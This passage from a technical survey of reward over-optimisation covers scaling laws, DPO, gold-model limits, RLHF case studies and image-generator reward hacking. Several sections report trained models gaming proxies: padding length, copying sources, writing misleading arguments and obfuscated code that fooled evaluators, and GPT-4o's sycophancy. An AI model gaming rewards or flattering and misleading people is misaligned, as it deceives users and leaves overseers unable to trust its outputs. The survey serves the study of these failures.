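| 54.6 | 7.39 | out of reach | **1.48** |
| 100 | 10 | out of reach | 1.39 |

Best-of-n peaks at a KL of 9 nats, which takes about 22,000 samples per prompt, and its curve returns to zero at four times that KL. The PPO curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its own peak, because the logarithm in its formula makes it fall more slowly.

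Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then ran n = 60,000, where the gold scores matched the formula's prediction. The support for the PPO formula is weaker. Fits to the low-KL part of the runs extrapolated well, but the researchers had already seen the rest of the data when they chose the formula. The PPO formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes.

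They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which grow roughly in proportion to d but not closely enough for accurate predictions. This makes the results less useful in an ordinary training run, where the developer can see only the proxy score.

### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation. With 90,000 comparisons and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. For PPO, the coefficient a could be held constant across proxy sizes, while b fell as the proxy grew. The PPO peak depends exponentially on b, so small changes in b move it a lot. In the illustrative example, cutting b from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from 55 to 106 nats and raises the best gold score from 1.48 to 1.86.

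More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance, and optimising against them raised the gold score little. Adding new comparisons helped much more than repeating the same ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons reduced the held-out loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 reached 0.655; random guessing gives 0.693. Larger proxies improved faster above the 2,000-comparison threshold but did not need much less data to reach it. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

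Held-out accuracy can't replace these curves. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and reward models of similar accuracy led to policies of different quality.

More surprisingly, the larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost identical. The comparison covers only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may break down for models that can.

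The PPO formula also gives a rough estimate of how much it helps to collect new labels and retrain the reward model during optimisation. If the coefficients stay the same and each of k rounds covers an equal share of the distance d, the final gold score rises by b·d·log k. The paper did not test this prediction, which must fail for large k because each round then covers a very short distance, where the formula does not hold.

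### Why KL cannot compare different methods

Best-of-n improves the gold score, and later lowers it, at smaller KL divergences than PPO does. In the example, best-of-n peaks at 9 nats. A developer who stopped PPO at that divergence would get a gold score of 1.14, but could have reached 1.48 by continuing.

Best-of-n and PPO use KL differently. Best-of-n only selects among replies from the reference model, and its KL grows with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step starts from the previous step's policy, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Part of this divergence is unrelated to the reward. If a reply contains ten places where the reference model chooses evenly between two equally good synonyms, a model that always chooses the first has a KL of 10 × log 2 = 6.9 nats from the reference model, more than best-of-1,000, although its replies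 are no better or worse.

A serious change in behaviour can also produce a small divergence. If the reference model gives a disastrous reply once in a million attempts and the trained model gives it once in a hundred, the divergence increases by only about 0.08 nats.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a higher proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. OpenAI makes the same point about KL with the phrase "not all nats are equal". KL is still useful for comparing runs of the same method. Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in the PPO runs behind the fitted curves, because adding one had widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

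### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model, which might seem to remove the thing that gets over-optimised. It relies on the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Rearranging this expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a constant for each prompt

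DPO substitutes this expression into the pairwise loss for reward models and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The constant cancels because both replies answer the same prompt. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, use the same difference between log ratios with other loss functions.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using all three methods and seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, and many runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

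Gao and colleagues' PPO formula, with the win rate in place of the gold score, fitted these results with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The results therefore confirm that the win rate rises and then falls, but not the exact shape of the curve. Each win rate was measured on 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points.

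The degree of over-optimisation depended on model size. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and deteriorated almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. This need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' result for policy size, because in direct methods the same network is both policy and implicit reward model, so making it larger improves both.

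The decline occurs because the loss constrains only the replies in the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, and the reference model gives the first two equally often. The data contain one vote for the first over the second and one vote the other way. The DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever the trained model also gives these two replies equal probability. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 minimise the loss, and so do 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, even though nobody has judged the third reply. Rafailov and colleagues confirmed in a small simulated task that all three methods can move substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

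Generating new replies during training reduces over-optimisation. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared two versions of IPO on four datasets. The offline version trained on fixed pairs of replies, while the online version trained on new pairs generated by the current model and labelled by a proxy preference model. Performance, as measured by a golden preference model, rose and then fell for both versions, but the online version reached a higher peak on every dataset.

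Tang and colleagues measured both versions against KL, which is a doubtful basis for comparing methods, but the difference in peak height does not depend on the choice of axis. They pooled results from many settings for the offline version and used one fixed configuration for the online version, which if anything favoured the offline version. They found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data convincingly explained the gap. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) suggests that offline methods restrain drift poorly because they never sample from the model they are training.

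### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min(K, log M) )

The proof assumes a simplified setting in which the true reward of each possible response is drawn independently from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the responses is relevant. The reference policy picks a relevant response independently of the rewards, while the trained policy's choice can depend on the M comparisons. Two separate limits apply in this setting.

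The limit from KL comes from a standard inequality. For any positive number t, the average gain is at most

K/t + t·σ²/2

Rewards far above average are rare under the reference policy, and a policy with a small KL divergence from it can't make them common. Setting t = √(2K)/σ makes the bound as tight as possible and limits the gain to at most σ·√(2K). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also derive limits that grow with the square root of KL.

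The number of comparisons limits the expected reward the policy can earn. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing one outside this set earns only the average reward. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM Gaussian draws, whose expected maximum is at most σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

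To show that a policy can come close to the smaller of these limits, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair to rank them all. The policy draws a random group of about e^K relevant responses from this set and picks the highest-ranked one. This uses at most K nats and achieves a gain of the same order as the limit. The argument still works with noisy labels, but it takes more comparisons to average out the errors.

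The data limit rises slowly with more data. Let σ = 1 and p = 0.01. With 10,000 comparisons the limit is 3.26 standard deviations, and KL beyond 5.3 nats can't raise it. With 100,000 comparisons the limit is 3.90 and the useful KL budget is 7.6 nats. Ten times the data therefore raises the limit by 20% and the useful budget by 2.3 nats. In practice nobody knows p, which represents how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others, so the rule gives the change in budget for more data but not the budget itself.

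The formula describes the height of the peak but not the decline after it. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, so optimising it harder never lowers the expected true reward. The decline occurs in real experiments because their proxies are worse than this ideal.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy allowed on 128 new prompts. With clean labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation across proxy sizes. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones, it explained 95% to 96%.

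These fits clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for the square root around the logarithm is weaker. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, log M explained 99.0% of the variation and √(log M) explained 99.2%, and with noisy labels log M did slightly better. The two expressions are hard to tell apart because they are almost proportional over this range of M. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, however, √(log M) fit better.

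Every training prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The gains may therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and policy tilting, but not PPO. Policy tilting weights each of 8,192 sampled replies by the exponential of its proxy score. It approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, but it can only choose among replies the reference model has already written, and it can move at most log 8,192, or about 9 nats, from that model. PPO can learn to write replies that would almost never appear in such a sample. It also uses KL differently, so a KL limit that suits best-of-n may not suit PPO.

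### What a gold model cannot reveal

Gold models also make mistakes. In the sponge riddle, the best of 30,000 replies was "A pothole is a structural vulnerability", followed by a remark about damage to vehicles. The gold model scored this reply 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so it wrongly indicated that the extra search had found a better answer.

If a proxy and a gold model share an error, both scores can rise together by exploiting it, and the curve shows an improvement. Shared errors are likely because the proxy is trained on the gold model's labels. If the gold model overrates long replies, the proxy will learn to do the same. Gao and colleagues also built all their reward models on the same GPT-3 architecture. Aouad and colleagues used different model families for gold and proxy, which may remove some shared errors but not those in the labels.

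The gold model can also share errors with people, because it learned from human comparisons and labellers sometimes choose a reply that only appears to do what they wanted. Gao and colleagues call this gap between labels and human intent the main limitation of their work. A falling gold score may also be the gold model's error, since optimisation can produce replies unlike anything in its training data.

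A gold model can agree well with people and still fail to show the over-optimisation that occurs with human labels. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared three sources of labels for training chat models: crowdworkers, a varied set of simulated labellers with random errors added, and a single GPT-4 prompt. Win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued with the crowdworkers and the noisy simulation, but they did not fall with the single GPT-4 prompt. Yet the GPT-4 labels agreed with the majority of human labellers more often than the noisy simulation's labels did.

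The probable reason is that human labels are less consistent. A typical human label differed from the majority of other human labels 35% of the time, compared with 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. Inconsistent labels produce a worse proxy, which fails sooner. Gao and colleagues used perfectly consistent labels because sampled ones gave noisier results, so their curves may peak later than curves based on the same number of human labels. They still saw clear declines, perhaps because their proxies were much smaller than the gold model.

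Consistent labels are still useful for training, although they were worse than noisy ones for predicting when to stop. In *AlpacaFarm*, people preferred replies from the model trained on GPT-4's consistent labels to those of a fixed baseline 50% of the time, compared with 43% for the model trained on the noisy simulation and 55% for one trained on human labels.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) derives its gold model from Reddit votes on stories, and describes that model as a "learned anchor", not an independent measure of writing quality. Used as an anchor, a gold model can show where on the curve human labels are most useful. A developer can ask people to compare replies from the model at the peak of the gold curve with replies from a model well past it. With 2,500 comparisons, this would test whether people also prefer the model from the peak, without labelling the whole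 curve.

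## What happened when language models were trained on human preferences

Several projects have had people, rather than a gold model, judge the trained model's replies. Bad results usually had one of two causes. In some cases the reward model gave high scores to text that people disliked. In others it predicted people's judgements well, but those judgements were a poor guide to quality, often because the labellers were short of time. More comparisons or a larger reward model can help with the first problem but can make the second worse, because the reward model then reproduces the mistaken judgements more accurately. Telling the two apart requires a slower, better-informed check of some of the outputs.

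### Summaries that copied their source

Ziegler and colleagues needed few labels to teach a language model a style. Labellers chose the most cheerful of four continuations of a book excerpt. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model beat the original on 88% of new excerpts, by majority vote of three labellers. Another model, trained to write vivid descriptions, won on 86%. Training on 20,000 choices brought almost no further gain. Human labels also worked better than using a classifier of Amazon reviews as the reward. The cheerful model won 77% of comparisons against a model trained with that classifier.

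Summarising was harder to teach. With 60,000 labels, the model's win rates were:

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96% | 91% |
| Model trained by imitation | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The researchers found it worrying that the model had beaten human writers. The model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Its main skill was choosing where to copy from. It began by repeating the post's first three words for 28% of all posts, but for only 0.2% of posts that opened with a greeting or a filler word such as "okay".

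The instructions told labellers to mark down inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues judged 26 of 30 copied Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from the imitation-trained model, which often swapped names or merged unrelated sentences. The labellers were therefore rewarding accuracy. But accuracy doesn't easily explain why they preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its human-written summary 97% of the time. The researchers suspect that some labellers mainly checked for copying, because that is a quick way to confirm accuracy.

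When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed 38% of the time according to the appendix, or 46% according to the main text. Random choice would give 25%. The reward model had learned what the labellers preferred, so the fault lay in the labels and the instructions they were given.

### The same task with closer supervision

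To fix the labelling, Stiennon and colleagues trained each labeller on examples, answered questions in a shared chat room, and kept comparing the labels with their own. Before seeing the post, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The project collected about 65,000 comparisons, not many more than before.

Labellers preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the post authors' own summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times as large, and about 70% for a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters.

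Some of that advantage came from length, because the trained models wrote close to the 48-token limit. To adjust for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted each verdict from which two models were compared and the log ratio of the summaries' lengths. With that log ratio set to zero, which represents summaries of equal length, the larger model's preference rate fell to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over an imitation-trained model of the same size.

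Heavy copying did not return. About 46% of the word pairs in the larger model's summaries matched the post, compared with 49% for the imitation-trained model. Better labels may not be the only reason. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to summarise by imitation, and in the earlier project this starting point alone had cut whole-sentence copying on Reddit posts from 71% to 6%.

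The new project also showed that the earlier labellers were only partly to blame. Its own labellers, despite their training, preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary. The researchers reread the 20 cases where this preference was strongest. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. On news, then, the labellers had often been right, because the references were poor. On Reddit posts, however, the new labellers gave copied openings low marks, which supports the suspicion that the earlier ones had relied on a shortcut. The comparison is rough, because Stiennon and colleagues had discarded very short and very long references.

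### Over-optimisation as people saw it

Stiennon and colleagues also tested over-optimisation with human labellers, whose judgements gold models are meant to replace. They trained a series of summarisers against an earlier version of their reward model, varied the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

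Divergence from the starting model was very sensitive to the penalty coefficient β. Three of the runs against this reward model used β = 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 and ended with divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats respectively, so halving β increased the divergence fivefold.

The most extreme samples came from a model at about 250 nats. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a job search followed the same template, in which somebody "stubbornly postponees" something, the consequences are bad, and the writer begs for help. Each summary still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

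The summaries probably begged for help because most of the training posts came from relationship forums, where people usually want advice. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from a different forum, one for embarrassing stories, their final reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the altered version higher 66% of the time. The strange summaries came from optimising against an earlier reward model of the same size, which probably had the same mild bias, and heavy optimisation turned that bias into a standard ending.

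The labellers recognised the bad summaries as bad, so the error in this case was in the reward model. It had been trained on comparisons in which even the most heavily optimised summaries came from a model only 3.2 nats from its starting point, so its scores at 19 or 250 nats were extrapolations to text unlike its training data. The team later added comparisons of the optimised models' summaries to the training data.

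The researchers used best-of-n sampling, with up to 2,048 samples, to separately optimise three reward models and ROUGE, a word-overlap score. Human preference peaked earlier and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models. At any given average reward, people rated best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally, although PPO had moved further from the starting model in KL divergence. Gao and colleagues later saw a similar pattern with a gold reward model.

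Good summaries are also harder to rank. The table shows how often each judge agreed with a labeller on pairs of summaries from the same 6.7-billion-parameter model:

| Judge | Imitation-trained model | Feedback-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 71% | 60% |
| Reward model | 70% | 62% |
| ROUGE | 57% | 50% |

After training, ROUGE predicted which summary a labeller would prefer no better than chance. The reward model still agreed with the labeller about as often as a second labeller did, but neither agreed very often. When agreement is that low, each further comparison gives less information about which summary is better.

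### Longer replies

The reward models in the summarisation project also favoured length more than people did. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits and other labellers to judge the edits. When an edit made a summary longer, people and the larger reward model both preferred the edited version 89% of the time. When an edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time and the reward model 66%.

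In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from PPO came from this bias. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and artificial preferences between chat replies that a model wrote to be good or bad on request (RLCD).

They sorted the replies into bins 20 tokens wide and compared each bin's average reward before and after training. The reward would have risen within the bins if the model had learned to write better replies of the same length. If it had only learned to write longer replies, they would have moved to higher-scoring bins.

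| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the extra reward came from writing longer answers. The effect was less extreme on Stack, perhaps because its answers were already close to the length limit.

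The last row comes from a reward that ignores what the reply says:

reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 100-token answer scores 0.64 and a 150-token answer scores 0.96, regardless of correctness. Models trained on this length-based score had almost exactly the same win rate against the original model as those trained on learned reward models.

The judges were language models simulating human annotators, and they may also favour length, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight replies from the original model gave 141 tokens and won only 48%. Without the KL penalty, training with the length reward produced still longer answers, which won 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty ruled out padding and repetition,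 so the model added words by making its answers more descriptive. Some of the additional length may therefore have been useful.

This distortion comes from both people's preferences and the reward models trained on them. In the WebGPT data, people chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. The reward model trained on those choices gave scores that had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. Its confidence was low on most of its training examples, and where it was high, rightly or wrongly, the model mostly favoured the longer answer. The model exaggerated people's slight preference because length is easy to detect.

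Removing the length imbalance from the data gave mixed results. The researchers discarded comparisons until longer and shorter replies won equally often. This worked very well on Stack, where the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and won 57% of comparisons against ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, the reward model became barely better than chance at predicting preferences, and on RLCD its scores still correlated with length at 0.62.

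### Losses on other tasks

Preference training can also damage abilities that the comparisons don't test. OpenAI found this in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Labellers strongly preferred its replies to GPT-3's, but it did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation.

The team's remedy was to keep training on ordinary text while maximising the reward:

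objective = average KL-penalised reward + γ · average of log π_θ(pretraining text)

The last term falls if the model gets worse at predicting the kind of text GPT-3 learned from, and γ sets the term's weight. Paulus and colleagues had fixed their summariser in a similar way, by adding an imitation loss. For InstructGPT, the extra term reduced the losses in performance without removing all of them, and it worked better than a larger β. One reason may be that the KL penalty measures drift only on replies to the training prompts, not on other kinds of text.

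This could happen without any mistake by the labellers or the reward model. The labellers were comparing replies to users' instructions, and their judgements could be sound without protecting a skill that those instructions rarely required, so better labels on the same prompts would not have helped.

### More convincing, but no more correct

Human ratings are a misleading measure of success when they can rise without the answers improving. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this happens on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a hard problem.

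They trained the question-answering model with PPO on two reward models, one built from judgements of similar arguments and one from general chatbot preferences. The programming reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. They chose this reward because their evaluators tended to write a few simple tests. The reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than true correctness correlated with human verdicts (0.49).

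Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Training barely changed how often the answers and programs were correct, but the share that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points.

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
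| Wrong verdicts before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The last two rows cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the change. In the first column, evaluators choosing between two options ended up doing worse than chance.

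The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, the model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it invented was more plausible. Its wrong programs had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, which made them hard to read. Evaluators therefore relied on their own tests, and the programs often passed them all. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but was easily recognised as wrong.

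By this account, the problem came from people's weaknesses, which the rewards had reproduced. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less when their answers were wrong.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a simpler explanation in the code for the question-answering experiments. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. The code also cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

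They then reran the version with the general reward model, giving both networks the full passage. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but removed the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passages therefore explain most of the failure to learn. The decline in the original experiment also depended on the older model or some other detail of the set-up.

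Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, since people in a hurry can't check long articles either. This is partly convincing, but their own evaluators had the passage, so the reward models had less information than the people they stood for. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the version with the specific reward model, so the measurements of how people reacted still stand. They show that a model that learned to argue without being able to find the answer can mislead hurried readers. They are weak evidence that preference training has this effect when the answer is available and the reward can depend on it.

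The programming result is better supported. The experiment's code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics doubt that these limits explain most of the effect, but they did not retrain the model. However, the reward was a deliberately weak pair of tests, so the result is better evidence about what happens when a designer copies people's checking habits than about learned reward models.

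### The GPT-4o rollback

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It became a public problem for OpenAI in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

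OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how fresh data and the model's memory of past conversations were used. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. According to OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the new signal probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

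A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

frank reply: 1.0 − 0.4w
flattering reply: 0.6 + 0.3w

The frank reply scores higher than the flattering one when w is below 0.57. At w = 0.5 the frank reply scores 0.80 and the flattering one 0.75, while at w = 0.6 they score 0.76 and 0.78. Two changes that each shift the balance slightly towards user feedback could pass separate tests but together push w past the threshold. Once the flattering reply scores higher, further training steadily pushes the model towards flattery.

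OpenAI's checks before release mostly missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations gave good results, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update. It later said this was the wrong decision.

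Those trial results suggest the fault lay mainly in what people were judging. The feedback signal seems to have predicted users' immediate reactions correctly, so training on a more accurate model of thumbs-up clicks would have made ChatGPT flatter them more. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. User feedback also helped reveal the problem within two days of the full release. People can enjoy one flattering reply and still object to an assistant that flatters them all the time, but a button under each reply records only their immediate reaction to that reply.

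OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planning trials in which volunteers give feedback before some launches. It also committed to blocking a release over a model's behaviour even when the results of user trials are good, so an expert's concerns can now outweigh users' preferences.

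## What happened when image generators were trained on scores

Most failures in images are easy to catch if someone looks at the pictures. Almost anyone can see that a tennis racket is bent, including a hurried reader who might miss a false step in an argument. Loss of variety is harder to notice, because each picture may look fine until someone compares it with the others.

### Noise, lettering and cartoons

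Black and colleagues used DDPO, their policy-gradient method, to train Stable Diffusion on file size, with animal names as prompts. When smaller files earned more reward, the model removed the backgrounds and smoothed what remained. When larger files earned more, it added sharp edges and fine noise, which JPEG compresses poorly, until the animals disappeared and only noise remained. The reward measured file size exactly but did not depend on whether the image showed an animal.

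Another reward came from LLaVA, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. When prompted for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the picture. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Vision-language models can mistake writing in an image for a fact about the scene, and rough lettering was presumably easier to learn than counting.

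LLaVA worked better as a judge of pictures of animals doing human activities. It described each picture, and the reward measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description recovered. The original image generator had never successfully drawn "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have taught it nothing. It improved on the prompt because what it learned from easier prompts carried over.

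Nearly all of these pictures also became more like cartoons, although nobody had asked for that. Black and colleagues suggest this may be because most pictures of animals on bicycles in the original training data are cartoons, or because LLaVA recognises cartoons more easily. Only the second explanation would be a flaw in the reward. A designer could test for it by checking whether LLaVA describes photographs and cartoons of the same scene equally well.

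A similar drift towards drawings occurred when the reward was a predictor of aesthetic ratings, and the cause is clearer in that case. The predictor was trained on 176,000 human ratings, and the highest-rated images were mostly artworks.

Black and colleagues took the sample pictures in their paper from the last checkpoint before each model began to deteriorate, which they picked by eye. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but the samples therefore show each run near its best.

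### Judging by a score that training did not use

Nobody can inspect every picture, so researchers often train on one score and evaluate with another. Black and colleagues did this when they compared DDPO with DPOK, training on ImageReward for four prompts and evaluating with a separate aesthetic score. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score fell within the first 25,000 scored pictures. Black and colleagues did not consider the damage severe, and the pictures still looked good after 20,000 had been scored.

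Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, turned this into a standard test, which they call cross-reward generalisation. They plot the outside score against the training reward at many points in a run. Comparing methods at the same training reward is fairer than comparing them after the same number of steps, since a slow method can look safe just because its training reward has risen less.

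They treat either a fall or a slow rise in the outside score as a sign of over-optimisation. A slow rise doesn't meet the strict definition, and even a fall can be misleading, because the outside score is also a proxy. For example, a plain picture with exactly four wolves may be less beautiful than a dramatic one with six.

Two scores can agree because they miss the same flaws, so it is a mistake to trust them just because they agree. HPSv2 and PickScore both predict which of two images people will prefer, and both build on versions of the same image encoder, OpenCLIP-H. If that encoder loses a detail, such as the shape of a hand, neither score can reflect it. Sharing training data matters less than one might expect. *DiT-Reward* (2026) reports that reward models trained on the same preferences can push a generator in different directions, because their architectures and earlier training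 differ.

The choice of outside score can therefore decide the verdict. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, used Flow-GRPO to train FLUX, an open image generator, on HPS-v2.1:

| Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 (training reward) | 0.310 | 0.367 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.703 |
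| Q-Align (image quality) | 4.922 | 4.969 |
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| Aesthetic rating | 6.417 | 5.888 |
| CLIP (match to the prompt) | 0.315 | 0.283 |
| GenEval (objects, colours, positions) | 0.663 | 0.517 |

The fall in the GenEval score shows that the model had become much worse at drawing what the prompt described. A developer who checked only ImageReward and Q-Align would have concluded that training had worked.

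### Two suspected causes within training

Models can exploit a flawed reward, and Zhang and colleagues argue that two features of the training process make this exploitation worse.

The first, a mismatch with what they call the temporal inductive bias of diffusion models, is that DDPO gives all 50 denoising steps the same reward, based only on the finished picture. Their method, TDPO, adds a small critic network that looks at each half-finished picture and predicts the final score. The reward for a step is then

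step reward = final score − critic's prediction at that step

If the final score is 6.0 and the critic predicted 5.5 early on and 5.9 near the end, the early step gets 0.5 and the late one 0.1. PPO does the same subtraction with its value network, so the idea is less new than its name suggests. TDPO also updates the model separately for each denoising step, which gives 100 updates per round of sampling, compared with 2 in the standard DDPO code. When Zhang and colleagues gave DDPO 100 updates as well, it learned faster but over-optimised more, so more frequent updates can't explain TDPO's advantage.

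The second suspected cause is primacy bias, the tendency of a network to overfit data from early in training. Researchers in other areas of reinforcement learning had blamed dormant neurons, whose output is close to zero on all inputs, and had restored the network's ability to learn by resetting them to random values. In TDPO's critic, resetting the dormant neurons made over-optimisation worse, and resetting every neuron made it worse by a smaller amount. Resetting only the active neurons, once every ten rounds, reduced it.

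Zhang and colleagues conclude that the active neurons carry the bias and that the dormant ones limit over-optimisation. But the resets may work just by leaving the critic with fewer active neurons, since they raised the share of dormant neurons, and neurons that went dormant stayed dormant. Resetting active neurons in the generator destroyed most of what the model had learned.

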